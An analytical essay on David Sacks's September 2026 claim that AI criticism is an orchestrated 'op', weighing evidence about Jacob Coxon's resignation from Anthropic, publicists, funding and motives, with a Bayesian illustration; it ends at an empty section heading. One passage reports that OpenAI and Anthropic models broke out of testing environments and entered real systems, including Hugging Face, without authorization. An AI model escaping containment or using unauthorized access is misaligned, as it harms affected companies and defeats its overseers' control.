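# David Sacks's claim that criticism of AI is an orchestrated "op"

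## Who is David Sacks, and what was he responding to?

David Sacks is an American technology investor who advises President Donald Trump on science and technology. In September 2026 he said on Fox that criticism of artificial intelligence was a well-orchestrated "op". An "op", short for "operation", is a planned effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it, or why. The same month, Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Both men were responding to public alarm that began on 8 September, when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused his industry of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, the heads of Anthropic and two other leading AI companies said publicly that development should slow down.

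Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, are among the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models in existence at a given time. People in the field usually call these companies the frontier labs. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, and they have long pitched it as more safety-minded than the other leading developers (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

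### Sacks's offices

Sacks made his career in Silicon Valley as a founder and investor. He is a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he co-founded in 2017, which holds stakes in AI companies. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) uses the podcast's name as shorthand for the president's approach to AI, which Basu calls accelerationist because it favors building as fast as possible.

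Trump picked Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, before taking office (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). In Washington, a "czar" is an official who coordinates policy on one subject. Sacks did the job as a special government employee, a temporary status with a cap of 130 days' work in any twelve months. Only days worked count toward the cap, so he could stay for more than a year.

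The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a watchdog group plainly hostile to Sacks, credits him with co-writing the White House AI Action Plan, which called for removing "onerous regulation" and speeding up permits for data centers and chip factories. The group also names him as the author of an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. On 26 March 2026, Sacks announced that he had reached the end of his time and was stepping down. Bose, covering the announcement for Reuters, noted that the government had loosened Biden-era limits on shipping AI chips to China during his tenure.

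He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, according to Scientific American (2026). Accounts from March differ on whether Sacks remained AI czar. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* cites a senior adviser to the president who said he would. Consistent with that, Trump's order on the council reserves one of its two chairs for the holder of that office. But Sacks said on television that his time was up, and the watchdog's July profile lists him as the former czar.

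PCAST has little power. Trump created it by executive order on 23 January 2025 (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). Its members advise the president on science, technology, education and innovation policy and give him technical information. Agencies must give the co-chairs the information they request, as far as the law allows, and the co-chairs can request security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified matters. The order does not let the council write or block regulations or give instructions to companies or agencies. The council can have at most 24 members, who are unpaid, and it expires in January 2027 unless Trump extends it.

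Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that almost all of PCAST's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, and hardly any were university scientists. The heads of Nvidia and Meta both have seats.

By September, Sacks was an outside adviser and what he said on Fox had no official force, though he probably had more influence than that suggests. CBS News still called him Trump's top adviser on AI in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from a 14 September interview. Trump didn't name a new czar, the intelligence chief Jay Clayton, until October, Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

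### Coxon's resignation

Worry inside the AI labs had been building all summer. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 of the labs' employees signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

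That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also announced, about a week apart, that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems without authorization. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Both labs paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

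He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes as a hypothetical future AI's ability to improve its own capabilities automatically. The fear is that each generation of models would build a stronger one, faster than people could understand or contain the process.

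Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the thread at length. Coxon expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" soon, and he expected them to acquire real power and resources. He wrote that the people building them earnestly believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. This kind of danger is usually called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

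Coxon thought that people who believed this kept building for different reasons at each of his two employers. At OpenAI, he said, many had not really taken in the stakes. At Anthropic they had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first", convinced that no one else would act responsibly and that they must therefore do it themselves. The second charge is more interesting because Coxon accepts that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes and mean well, yet still finds the result unacceptable. He wrote that a gamble of that size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the workplace chat program.

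He wanted coordination, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements on pace between American labs more achievable. He was less optimistic about the rest of the world, and wrote that preventing a global race might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He asked other lab researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether to keep working because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reads this as a call to follow his lead. If that means resigning, the researcher asked for less than that in the passages quoted here.

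The thread contained no evidence of a cover-up. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview from the following day, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive to him, and that it could help people justify pushing ahead. He had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake, but did call it inadequate to the pressure around it. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

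In the harshest line of the thread, "neither company is acting responsibly", he was judging the whole enterprise and cited no specific breach that an outsider could investigate. His claim about what his colleagues believed was easier to check because they could speak for themselves, and some did within a day.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave as its makers intend. He wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. In the same post, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

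Hubinger then clarified that today's models are low risk and that he worries about a future AI that could become far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. This qualification spread less widely than the number. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* also notes that he and Coxon were discussing different periods, since Coxon's warning concerned the end of the 2020s and Hubinger's estimate runs well into the 2030s. "Jacob is correct" is therefore better evidence that the belief is sincere than that the date is right.

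The 10% is a degree of personal belief, since there are no past cases from which to compute it. Inside a lab, it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while almost nobody outside would board a plane on those odds. The figure was not unusual. The same article reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner who helped found the field, put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk put it as high as 20%. Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader category. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Many of the people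 who had argued over such numbers for years came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and is a large funder of work on AI risk.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon, in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behavior. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near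 term".

Others in the field thought the forecast badly wrong. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he thought AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, were worth debating. He disputes the argument for runaway self-improvement, which holds that because AI tools already speed up AI research and surpass humans in some domains, such as mathematics, AI working on itself will become superhuman at everything relevant. Lambert answers that this underestimates the human bottlenecks in building models and allocating resources, and that the models' abilities are too uneven, with large gaps in intuition and creativity. He expects real gains from AI-assisted research, but much smaller ones than the labs' insiders expect.

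Lambert nonetheless judged that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of frontier lab employees hold similar views. Someone who thinks the extinction forecasts are poor can still accept that the forecasters believe them.

### From the resignation to the slowdown call

Politicians quickly took up the subject. By 9 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI.

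On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The title echoes the July statement, whose signatories had wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. Amodei went further, writing that the companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) summarizes his plan, which includes outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and coordination between companies and between governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*.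 Some technology executives objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

The next day, Trump took questions at his golf resort in Ireland and attributed the warnings to "negative forces" that he did not identify (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On American television that Sunday, Coxon called for international rules and for the United States and China to slow down together. Otherwise, he said, "we risk running the same race with China".

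Sacks replied to the chief executives on social media that they were setting the pace and could slow it themselves. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

This has some merit, because the men asking for a slowdown ran three of the companies accelerating AI development, and no law required them to train the next model. But Coxon and Marks had both described labs that keep going because they expect a less careful rival to take their place, and a promise among American companies would not bind a Chinese one. On 14 September, Sacks described the public mood to CBS News: "I think this is becoming a panic."

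## What did Sacks claim, and what would show it to be true?

The Fox remark is the hardest of Sacks's September statements to pin down because its exact wording, date and program are all uncertain. It may come from his interview with Laura Ingraham on *The Ingraham Angle* on 16 September. Sacks posted a clip of the interview, about six and a half minutes long, the next day. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026) listed the clip's on-screen captions and topics in *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night*. The topics included resistance to global AI rules and Sanders's call for a treaty with China. SmokingJoe's summary has no transcript and does not use the word "op".

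Another candidate is a conversation Sacks had with Larry Kudlow on Fox Business after leaving his job as AI czar. He spoke of "a moral panic" and said that "AI has become the new climate change", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On 16 September, Ingraham similarly compared the AI warnings to Al Gore's climate documentary and a 1983 television film about nuclear war. She presented them all as cases of liberals using fear to push an agenda, according to a summary of the segment in *Laura Ingraham* (SmokingJoe, 2026).

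Fox raised the idea of an op that week. The description of a 15 September episode of the *Will Cain Show*, FOX News Radio's *Trump Says the Fear Over AI Is a Hoax. Is He Right?* (2026), includes the question of whether Americans are living in "the biggest psy-op of the past decade". ("Psy-op" is military shorthand for a psychological operation.) Those are the show's words, not Sacks's. Without a clip or transcript, it is safer to treat "well-orchestrated op" as a paraphrase of Sacks than as a quotation.

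### What reporters quoted

Other statements Sacks made in the same days are better supported. He told CBS News that the mood was becoming a panic and offered the coming midterms as a reason, saying "there is an incentive for political actors to try and amplify the fear". Kaloi (2026), in *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, quotes this passage and his message to the AI companies that it was "on them" to make their products safe, and that if they couldn't, they should "step aside for people who can do that".

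On 16 September Sacks appeared by video at a Politico event in Washington and blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage for fears about AI. "We've seen this playbook, this fear-mongering playbook, over and over again," he said (Rozen, 2026, *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*). Rozen wrote that this echoed Trump, who had called the AI executives' requests for federal rules a "hoax" two days earlier. The same day, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that Sacks had suggested someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Of these statements, that one comes closest to calling the criticism an "op".

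He also said at the Politico event that the country needed no new regulation, because developers would be "liable" if problems arose. Much of his case depends on this. The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful about harms that it could afford to pay for. It works less well for harms that exceed the company's value, since the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, and it does nothing to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. So relying on liability is reasonable if the worst warnings are wrong, but the fact that developers would be liable is no evidence against those warnings.

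### Five claims in one word

An op requires someone to run it, and Sacks's statements point to politicians, advocacy groups, the press and, in a 2025 accusation, Anthropic. They have different goals. A candidate who runs against AI gains if voters are frightened in November, while an AI company that wants favorable rules needs lawmakers to trust it. If they all stoked the same fear out of self-interest, without ever having spoken to one another, it wouldn't be an op.

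"Op" combines at least five claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that someone coordinated the publicity, that hidden money paid for it, that the AI companies gain from it, that it manufactured the public's concern, and that the warnings are therefore false.

The claim of coordination is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "op". An editorial by the website Issues & Insights, excerpted in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026), argues from experience in public relations that stories don't become hot topics by accident, so the sudden panic "can't be organic". Stephen Hawking had given much the same warning about AI twelve years earlier, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so three years earlier. The argument would be stronger if it added that three chief executives called for a slowdown within four days of one resignation.

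Evidence from before 8 September could settle the matter, such as a publicist's contract, drafts of the thread sent between Coxon and an advocacy group, or proof that journalists had the story in advance. Agreement afterwards is much weaker evidence, because people who share a belief will back each other up even when nobody has arranged it. An op also has to be secret. Someone must have organized the more than a thousand lab employees who signed the July statement on pacing, but they signed it openly, so it was a campaign and not an op.

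The editorial's premise about hot topics is doubtful in any case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 that came before Coxon's, several from people senior to Coxon. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million. If an operator could make such a warning spread at will, it is odd that the earlier ones, from better-known people, drew so many fewer views.

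Lichtenberg's alternative is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can set off a cascade. Nobody has shown that this happened to Coxon's thread, but sudden popularity is poor evidence of a planner because a cascade can produce it without one.

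Hidden money would make the charge more serious. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks had made a version of it in 2025, against a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". ("Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe.) At its strongest, the claim is that a few donors pay for many groups that look independent, and the public mistakes one opinion for a consensus. Undisclosed payments to a speaker would support this, as would grants that required a particular message. Grants that a foundation itself publishes are evidence of funding and perhaps of influence, but not of concealment. Evidence that Coxon took no money from anyone would clear Coxon, but not the groups that took up the cause.

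Sacks wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, adds that Sacks held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means rules that end up serving the firms they regulate, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Lobbying records could support the accusation if they showed that a company that warns the public about AI was asking legislators for rules that it already meets and its competitors can't afford to meet. Evidence that the company backed rules whose costs fell mainly on itself would count against the accusation. The fact that a company gains from a warning doesn't show that it planned the warning or that the warning is wrong.

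The fourth claim, that the campaign manufactured public concern, goes further than what Sacks told CBS. He said political actors had an incentive to "amplify" fear, and they can only amplify a fear that some people already have. For the stronger claim to be true, most people must not have worried about AI until advocates and journalists made them worry, and the worry must fade once the coverage stops. Polls can test this by comparing opinion before and after the coverage and checking whether any change lasts.

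The early signs are mixed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI rose further in the public's attention in one week than in the whole past year. The September coverage therefore mattered a great deal, but either propaganda or ordinary news could cause such a jump. Lichtenberg notes that opinion turned against data centers in three separate trackers in February and March, half a year before Coxon's thread. This is evidence of discontent that Coxon did not create, but people who object to data centers because of electricity bills do not necessarily fear extinction from AI.

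The last claim, that the warnings are false, matters most for policy. Even if investigators found secret payments, the government would still need to know whether the next generation of models will stay under human control. Evidence on that has to come from the technology: how models behave in tests, whether alignment methods hold up as models get more capable, and how much AI speeds up its own development. Sacks accepted this standard when he told Kudlow, "We're open to evidence", though he thought there was "very little" of it.

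### From a campaign to a falsehood

Even if someone proved the first four claims, concluding that the warnings are false would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true only by where it came from. A door-to-door smoke alarm salesman who tells every homeowner that the wiring is dangerous has an obvious motive, but his motive doesn't affect the wiring. An electrician would still have to inspect a house to find out whether its wiring is dangerous.

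The salesman's motive does matter to a homeowner who has no electrician and must rely on the salesman's word. If he would have said the same thing even if the wiring were fine, she learns nothing about the wiring from what he said.

Part of Coxon's thread is testimony of this kind. He reports that many executives are more frightened than they sound in the press. Outsiders can't hear what executives say in private, so the report's reliability depends on his honesty and on how much he was in a position to hear. But the companies themselves announced the summer's escapes from testing environments, which PBS reported had raised concerns about models going rogue. They did so weeks before Coxon resigned, and his motives have no bearing on whether the escapes happened.

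An example with invented numbers shows how much a campaign can do to discredit a warning. It uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose there are 1,000 possible worlds that all look alike to an outsider, and the danger from AI is serious in 100 of them, so the outsider's starting probability, or prior, is 10%. Insiders speak out with probability 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.3 if it isn't, since people sometimes raise the alarm in error.

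Insiders will then speak out in 60 of the 100 dangerous worlds and in 270 of the 900 others. An outsider who hears a warning must be in one of those 330 worlds, and 60 out of 330 is about 18%:

P(serious | warning) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

If there is also a campaign that would produce the same warnings whether or not the danger is serious, the outsider hears a warning in all 1,000 worlds. The danger is serious in 100 of them, so the probability is 10%, the same as before the warnings. Someone who had gone up to 18% because of the warnings should go back to 10% on learning about the campaign. The argument from an op is sound to that extent, but it gives no reason to go below 10%.

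People are unsure whether there was a campaign. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 50% chance of one, whether or not the danger is serious, and that a campaign always produces a warning. The chance of hearing a warning is then 0.8 if the danger is serious and 0.65 if it isn't, so after hearing one, the outsider should put the probability of serious danger at about 12%. Suspicion alone removes most of the increase, which may be why such accusations are so effective even without proof.

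A warning pushes the probability below 10% only if it is more likely when the danger is *not* serious. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.3, for example, gives about 5%. This could happen if campaigners with a real danger to point to published test results, and only those with nothing better resorted to a dramatic resignation. But someone would need to argue for that pattern separately, because the existence of a campaign doesn't establish it.

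Sacks's remark to Kudlow about "very little evidence" is a separate argument, and I think most readers would agree it is a better one, because it doesn't depend on who paid whom. If serious danger from AI would have produced clear signs by now, their absence would be a reason for calm. But Hubinger is also worried about future models, so both men would predict roughly the same absence of clear signs in 2026, and it does little to show which of them is right.

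Coordination can matter even when everyone involved is honest. With the numbers above, each independent warning doubles the odds that the danger is serious, so three would raise the probability from 10% to about 47%. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were colleagues at one company, and the other two spoke after Coxon's thread had spread. Lichtenberg describes an "information cascade", in which people stop weighing their own judgment and copy the group because the group seems to know more. If Hubinger and Marks had only copied Coxon, the three warnings would count as one, and the probability would again be 18%. Researchers who work on alignment every day presumably have views of their own, so the right figure is somewhere between 18% and 47%.

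Facts about a speaker's motives belong in the same calculation, because they change how likely he was to speak up if there were no danger. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up his shares makes a financial motive involving Anthropic less likely. The effect of his OpenAI equity is less clear, since a slowdown might cut its value or might protect the company from newer rivals. Fame is another possible motive, since the thread spread so widely.

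The Daily Wire attacked his standing instead, describing him as neither senior nor technically impressive, and asserted that he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". If he did, that would be real evidence of planning, and messages from the spring might show it. His rank affects how much he could know about executives' private opinions. It matters less to his central claim about what people in the labs believe, because Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it.

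### Sacks's own motives

We can apply the same test to Sacks by asking whether he would have called the alarm a panic even if the danger were serious. He has a financial interest in the debate. According to TheWrap, a New York Times review found that he held 708 technology investments, including 449 in companies tied to AI, and that many of those companies could benefit from policies he supports. His ethics filings didn't give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates he sold the assets he had promised to sell, so outsiders couldn't work out whether he had profited from his time in government. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said he had addressed potential conflicts before he started.

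Sacks's venture firm has invested in the defense contractor Anduril and Replit, an AI coding startup, according to the Revolving Door Project. Kaloi relays a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials privately researched whether Sacks could profit personally from blocking regulation. Their research is a sign of mistrust inside the administration, but it doesn't show what they found.

If someone with Sacks's investments and politics would call the alarm a panic whether or not it was justified, then his reassurance should neither lower nor raise the 10% estimate. A critic who concludes that AI is dangerous because Sacks has money in it commits the same fallacy as someone who dismisses the danger because effective altruists fund the people warning about it.

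Some of what Sacks says deserves more weight because it goes against his interest as an investor who opposes new rules. He told Kudlow that Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, was "at the level of a cyber weapon", and he accepted that some frontier models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. This admission also narrows the disagreement, because he accepts at least one serious danger from current models but doesn't think it follows that AI will cause a catastrophe or needs new regulation.

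Johnston argues that the backlash against AI safety itself looks like a messaging campaign. Using AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts pushing the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One of the nine was Sacks's point that liability law can substitute for regulation. All nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working for it, and Johnston's list includes Sacks's podcast, *All-In*. Johnston grants that safety groups are well funded and that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry.

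The spike is weak evidence for the same reason as the Issues & Insights editorial. People who already disliked effective altruism would have started posting that week without anyone telling them to, because that was when the news came out. The ties between the accounts are more suggestive, since they give some of the posters a shared interest and a way to coordinate. To show that they did coordinate, Johnston would need the same sort of records Sacks would need about Coxon, such as instructions or payments that predate the posts.

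## Was the researcher's resignation part of a coordinated campaign?

Coxon arranged publicity for his resignation before announcing it, so the announcement was coordinated at least in that sense. It is much less certain that anyone else was directing him. The strongest evidence of outside planning is a late-September report about a public relations firm, and it depends on unnamed sources.

### Before and after the post

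Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Coxon coordinated an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal before posting the thread. In an exclusive, a source gives one outlet a story before its rivals, and the outlet tends to give it more prominence in return. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an article on the marketing trade site ContentGrip, calls the thread and the newspaper story together a "hybrid launch" because they combined Coxon's own words with a national newspaper's reach. The thread drew nearly 76 million views overnight and passed 115 million the next day.

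Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on the same day as the thread. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose group, the AI Futures Project, wrote "AI 2027", a scenario about AI development getting out of control. Coxon later told TIME that the group inspired him and that he hoped to do work "in that vein". So it's plausible that the two men knew of each other's plans, though nobody has shown that they did. The timing could have been a coincidence. If it was deliberate, it needed little coordination, since Coxon could have learned the episode's release date with one text message and posted that day.

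Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) points out that Coxon had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday, the day after he posted.

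The speed of the responses is weak evidence of coordination, because a senator can comment on the news in minutes and Sanders already had a position on superintelligence to repeat. An organizer would also have needed influence over Cruz and Sanders, who agree on very little, and over politicians in a second country.

Lambert's account is the most useful one from these weeks, but part of it is guesswork. He states as facts that Coxon arranged the exclusive and that the Rogan episode came out the same day. He only suspects that Coxon told group chats of AI safety advocates about his plan beforehand, perhaps that morning, and asked them to spread the post. Lambert says this is normal practice. He says the chats could have included prominent politicians, but he thinks other politicians were more likely taking advantage of an issue that was gaining attention.

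Lambert concedes that all this looks like "a very well-executed, coordinated media campaign". He nonetheless calls it "an opportunistic media coordination" and rejects the idea of a mass political campaign, mainly because he thinks nobody, Coxon included, knew the post would spread so far. He offers no messages or documents to support this judgment about what other people expected. He also wrote before the report about the public relations firm appeared.

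### The public relations firm

The online publication Pirate Wires released that report on 24 September. According to its summary of the scoop, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), a firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. DEY. represents many of the best-known people who warn about AI risk. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organization.

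Whether Coxon's denial of outside help was true depends on when DEY. started working for him. A 27-year-old who wakes up to 76 million views and many interview requests has good reason to want a publicist, and a firm that already represents people with similar views is an obvious choice. If Coxon took on the firm that week, after the denial, then the denial was true when he made it, but if the firm was already working for him, he misled people about something they had good reason to ask.

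One of the sources, whom Pirate Wires describes as having direct knowledge, made the more serious allegation that DEY. had "preemptively" booked Nate Soares for interviews that overlapped with Coxon going public. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. If the source is right, the firm knew the date beforehand and had a second speaker ready, which would be more coordination than the group chats Lambert suspected.

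This is the best evidence that someone besides Coxon planned the resignation's publicity, and it comes from one anonymous person. Television and radio producers keep their emails, so it should be possible to confirm. A message from DEY. offering Soares for the week of 8 September, sent before that date and mentioning a coming resignation, would prove that the firm had planned around Coxon. An offer that didn't mention a resignation would prove less, because publicists pitch people like Soares all the time.

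### Press help and concealment

Even proof of that kind would not settle whether the affair was an op, because many people who speak out against a former employer get professional help. Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, gave them to the Wall Street Journal before revealing her name on television, and had help from a public relations firm. The publicity was carefully planned, but the documents were genuine and anyone could judge their contents.

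In a well-known case from 1990, by contrast, a fifteen-year-old girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told members of Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in Kuwait. Her audience didn't know that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington, or that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had helped prepare her testimony for a group funded by the Kuwaiti government. Human rights investigators later failed to substantiate her story. The organizers had hidden who she was and who their client was, and her listeners would have been more suspicious of her testimony if they had known either.

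Coxon used his own name, and the public knew which companies he had worked for. On the present evidence, at worst he hid a publicist who arranged interviews for people who agreed with him. That is much closer to Haugen's case. But Haugen had documents, while Coxon was asking people to take his word for what his colleagues believe, so a false statement about who was helping him would hurt him more than it would have hurt her.

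His line "This is not a marketing stunt" comes right after he says that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. He was denying that this belief is hype to sell AI, so hiring a publicist wouldn't make his denial false.

### Coxon's background

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build machines with human-level intelligence, at first took the resignation more or less at face value, but changed his mind after looking into Coxon's past. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had long believed in AI doom, joined the industry, and then chose his moment to go public, with help from the effective altruist network.

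Goertzel is right that Coxon was worried about AI before he took the job. According to the profile *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), he was still at school in Oxford when he came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that an AI far smarter than people could threaten their existence. He won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked as a biostatistician. In 2021, before he had worked on a frontier model, he held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a self-described "college of political technology" in London that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist grant funds.

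Coxon was already interested in existential risk before anything at work frightened him, but that doesn't make him unusual among his colleagues. Will DePue, who used to work with him, told the Wall Street Journal that Coxon was a "normal researcher". The profile takes this to mean that he understood the risks much as his peers did and was never their loudest critic. Goertzel says Coxon is "the real thing technically", and that he would probably hire him for pretraining work if it weren't for Coxon's views. Because Goertzel is a hostile writer, his praise is a good answer to the Daily Wire's claim that Coxon was technically unimpressive.

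Goertzel's most specific claim is that Coxon received a $20,159 grant in 2022 from a "long-term future scholarship" program run by the Good Ventures Foundation. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up the foundation, which is one of the largest funders of effective altruist causes. Goertzel credits the figure to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofit finances, and its reading of the foundation's filings. He also calls the exact amount "online gossip at this point", because he believes the records naming individual recipients are no longer public.

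Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 reports grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes. This supports part of the claim, but it doesn't confirm that Coxon received a grant or how much it was. A payment from the first half of 2022 would be on the previous year's return. Federal law requires private foundations to list their grantees and let the public inspect their returns, so the claim should be easier to check than Goertzel supposes. The scholarship is plausible, but the $20,159 figure is secondhand until someone identifies the entry.

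If the report of the scholarship is exactly right, Coxon received the money about four years before he resigned, and before he joined OpenAI. The foundation paid out about $321 million in the year covered by that return, nearly 16,000 times as much as the reported scholarship. The scholarship would show that a funder worried about AI once thought him worth supporting, and it may have helped him into the field, but it wouldn't show that anyone told him to resign. According to Goertzel, Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes it harder to cast Coxon as a funder's agent, since he was publicly attacking a company in which the funder had invested.

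Goertzel's "playbook" is the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement. By his account, it has for years told bright young people to take jobs at the leading AI labs and change them from within, which he says "isn't a stupid idea". The advice is public, and someone who follows it isn't necessarily under anybody's direction. Coxon's job also fits the theory poorly, because he spent three years on pretraining, helping to make the models more capable. A person sent in to slow the labs down would have been working against his own mission for most of that time, though he might have accepted that to gain credibility.

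The timing of the resignation is the remaining reason to suspect coordination. Goertzel says it "probably" wasn't much of a coincidence that Coxon resigned when it would have the greatest effect, but this is a guess. He also describes Coxon's fears as heartfelt.

### The shares he gave up

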